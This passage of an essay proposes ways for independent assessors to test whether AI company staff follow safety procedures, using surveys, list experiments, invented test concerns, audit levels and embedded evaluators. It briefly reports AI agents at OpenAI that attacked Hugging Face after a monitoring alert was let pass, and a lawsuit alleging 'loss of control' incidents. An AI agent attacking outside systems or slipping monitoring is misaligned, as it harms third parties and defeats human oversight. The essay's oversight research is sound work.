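Logs record whether a review came before a deployment, but not whether anyone felt free to object. An independent body could ask all staff anonymously about specific events, such as whether any deployment in their team in the past three months went ahead before its review was complete. It should compare managers' answers with those of frontline staff, because managers in hospitals and nursing homes tended to rate safety more favourably. Companies have few managers, so the comparison will be imprecise. If 80% of 40 managers and 60% of 400 other staff said that their company would accept a delay for safety, the true difference could be from about 7 to 33 percentage points.

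Some staff will not trust a promise of anonymity, and a list experiment gives them more protection. Half the staff see four harmless statements and report only how many are true of them. The other half see the same four plus "I have skipped a safety review". If the averages are 1.9 and 2.2, about 30% have skipped a review, but nobody can tell who. The estimate is imprecise, however, and even with 400 people in each half the margin of error would be around 14 points.

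The assessor can test the company's reporting channel more directly. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) requires managers to "promptly escalate issues" that staff bring to them. Staff can also use an anonymous line that OpenAI introduced in April 2024, according to its web page on the policy. With the approval of a board committee, the assessor could submit realistic but invented concerns and record how far each one gets and how fast.

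The invented concerns should be equally serious but differ in how much acting on them would disrupt the company's work. Some might require a correction to a document, and others a two-week delay to a launch. If the assessor sent ten of each, and managers passed on nine of the document concerns in time but only three of the launch concerns, the difference would be unlikely to arise by chance (p ≈ 0.02). It would show that the disruption a concern would cause affects whether managers pass it on. The assessor must reveal each test before anyone stops real work because of it. Tests should also be few, so that staff do not start to dismiss genuine reports as tests.

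The assessor could also take a random sample of real objections from meeting notes and review comments and find out whether managers accepted each one, rejected it with reasons or never answered. A company that rejects many objections may have good reasons. If the records contain no objections, people may have stopped raising them or raise them only in conversation. Over a longer period, the assessor could compare the pay, promotions and departures of people who objected with those of similar colleagues who did not.

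Delays can show how a company ranks safety against other work. The assessor would measure the time from the first record of a safety finding to a decision by someone with the authority to act. The calculation has to include unresolved findings, or a company could look fast by never deciding the difficult ones. The assessor would then compare the result with the time the same company takes to decide on commercial problems of similar difficulty. If an outage that affects customers reaches an executive in an hour and a warning about an AI agent takes three weeks, the company can act quickly but does not do so for safety.

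### Who could run the study

Brundage and colleagues divide possible audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At AAL-1, auditors spend a few weeks or months on one system and mostly rely on what the company tells them. At AAL-2, they spend months comparing release checklists, escalation logs and decision records with what staff say in interviews. At AAL-3, they can examine any process or decision over several years. At AAL-4, they assume the company may be trying to deceive them and make regular unannounced inspections.

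In January 2026 the paper described AAL-1 as the peak of existing practice, said AAL-2 could be ready by the middle of the year, and judged the two highest levels not yet feasible. Several of its contributors work for organisations that assess AI companies and would benefit from more demand for audits, but the paper openly describes what each level would miss.

Unannounced inspections appear only at AAL-4, together with methods such as taking hardware apart to look for tampering. The study described here is simpler, and an AAL-2 auditor could run it if the contract let the auditor choose the weeks. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that an audit at that level costs $1 million or more, about what OpenAI spends in two days on its review of past incidents.

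In September 2026 Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company with continuing access to staff, systems and records. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

Their access is narrower than an employee's, and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says Transluce's access is "not comparable". The pilot was to run for six weeks from early December. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends, decides on requests for further access, and can ask for redactions. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report.

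Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger project, with six people inside OpenAI for four months. They can talk to staff on an approved list. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In the same article, Sydney Von Arx, founder of a safety research group, says none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that no standards for such work exist yet.

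Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of Altman's pledge. Transluce's description of its access supports him. The restrictions on conversations would seriously hamper any study of practised safety, because staff may say less if they know that OpenAI will hear about the meeting. The restrictions matter less for checking logs. A narrow right to examine randomly chosen weeks could reveal more about everyday conduct than broad access by appointment.

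The four assessors are also studying something different, mainly the models and the tests and monitors that OpenAI applies to them. This could uncover important dangers, but it would not show whether staff complete a required review when nobody is checking.

Anthropic has promised its embedded evaluators access comparable to an employee's. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the first of these evaluators is the consultancy Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two already had a joint business group. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, the details of access and reporting were still undecided in October.

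On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as voluntary. Each company promised to have internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the findings. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets up no common auditor or single method of testing. A board committee could therefore commission this study but is not obliged to.

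Illinois will require audits from 2028. Their value for testing whether practice matches stated policy will depend largely on whether the auditors choose which cases to examine. Companies can sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code includes measures on risk culture. Two of its examples of a healthy culture are anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, and reporting channels that staff use and managers act on. The survey and the test reports described above would give a signatory evidence on both.

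| Arrangement | Status in late November 2026 | Unannounced access |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 and AAL-2 audits | Early AAL-1 audits done; AAL-2 proposed for leading companies | Not included, but a contract could add it |
| AAL-3 audits | Proposal | Continuous access and authority to examine anything |
| AAL-4 audits | Proposal | Yes |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | Agreements with four organisations | No, OpenAI approves access |
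| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | First evaluator named | Terms not settled publicly |
| White House accord | Signed, voluntary | Not specified |
| Illinois audits | Begin in 2028 | Untested |
| EU risk-culture measures | Apply to companies that signed the Code | No |

A court may find out more than any of them, because the parties to an American lawsuit can demand each other's documents. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, alleging 80 incidents of "loss of control" and a culture that puts growth before safety. But a court looks at conduct after something has gone wrong, so its evidence will have the same selection problem as an accident investigation.

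### Secrecy, consent and money

AI companies fear that assessors will carry trade secrets to competitors. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what embedded evaluators could publish, although both companies disputed parts of that account. One measure under discussion was to have employees observe the evaluators at work. This might protect secrets, but few engineers would criticise their managers in front of a colleague.

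This study needs little confidential information, and its main result would tell a competitor almost nothing useful. The result could be, for example, that staff completed the review beforehand for 101 of 130 deployments in announced weeks and 72 of 130 in ordinary weeks. The evidence behind disputed cases may be confidential, and the board committee could see it instead of the public. But one contract that Reuters saw bars evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent, so the company should agree before the study begins that the counts are not confidential.

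OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). This delay is sensible for a security hole, but fixes made during it should not change a compliance rate, because a review completed in March was still missing in January.

Staff have reason to worry about their privacy. After OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, one of them, Mikita Balesni, said that former colleagues feared their phones would be searched for messages to outsiders. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) quotes him and reports that OpenAI disputed his account. The study can avoid private messages, and the assessor can replace names with codes before anyone scores the records. The study should not publish figures for teams so small that readers could identify a person.

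Asking each person to consent to each check would spoil the comparison, but staff can consent to the study as a whole. They would know that checks will happen and what happens to the data, but not which weeks the assessor will compare. Sending managers test reports deceives them, so it needs approval from an ethics committee, and the assessor should tell them afterwards that the reports were tests.

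The Gujarat trial showed how much it can matter who chooses and pays the auditor. Brundage and colleagues call for research into alternatives to payment by the audited company, with progress by the end of 2026. Transluce takes no fee from OpenAI, which removes one conflict of interest, but it still depends on the company's goodwill for future access. A better arrangement would copy Gujarat's by having an independent body draw assessors by lot and pay them from a common fund. However, few organisations have the expertise, so there might be only a handful to draw from.

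Limited time is also a problem. *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered less reliable than people. Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. Simple software can compare two times in a log, but people should grade the quality of the reviews.

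### Few companies, rare decisions and constant logging

There are only a few frontier AI companies, and the first to volunteer for the study would probably be the more confident ones. This limits what researchers could say about the industry, but they could still measure the gap between stated and practised safety at a single company, because the study compares weeks and teams inside that company. Comparing companies would require them to define deployments and reviews in the same way. Even then, six companies would be too few to show why some have larger gaps than others.

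Rare and serious decisions are harder to test, and no study of this kind can measure precisely how a company handles them. A company might decide three times in a year whether to withhold a dangerous model. Even if it decided properly each time, its true rate of bad decisions could be as high as 63% by the standard used above for the 60 checks.

The company can write down in advance which test result would stop a release and who would decide, and give the assessor a dated copy. When a result comes in, outsiders can compare the decision with the promise. The assessor can also run drills in which executives receive an invented but realistic warning shortly before a launch. Executives may suspect a drill and behave well, so a good response is weaker evidence than a bad one. Routine reviews also provide some evidence if people who skip small checks also ignore large warnings, but nobody has established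 that this is true in AI companies.

A log affects conduct only if people expect someone to read it and act on it, so staff at an AI company that logs everything could still behave differently when they think no one is checking, though the company might object that they are never unobserved. In June 2026 OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert about the agents that later attacked Hugging Face, and staff let the test continue. The study would show whether expecting an outsider to read the log changes how staff behave. If compliance is high and equal in all three kinds of week, constant logging may well be the reason, in which case it makes the company safer.

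The assessor would not then know whether staff would follow the rule without the log. That matters when monitoring breaks down and for decisions people make in conversation. Switching off the monitoring of powerful agents to find out would be reckless. The assessor could instead look at periods when part of the logging failed by accident, and work out what staff did from other traces, such as messages or the times reviewers opened documents. Those periods will be short and may coincide with other problems, so they can give only a rough answer.
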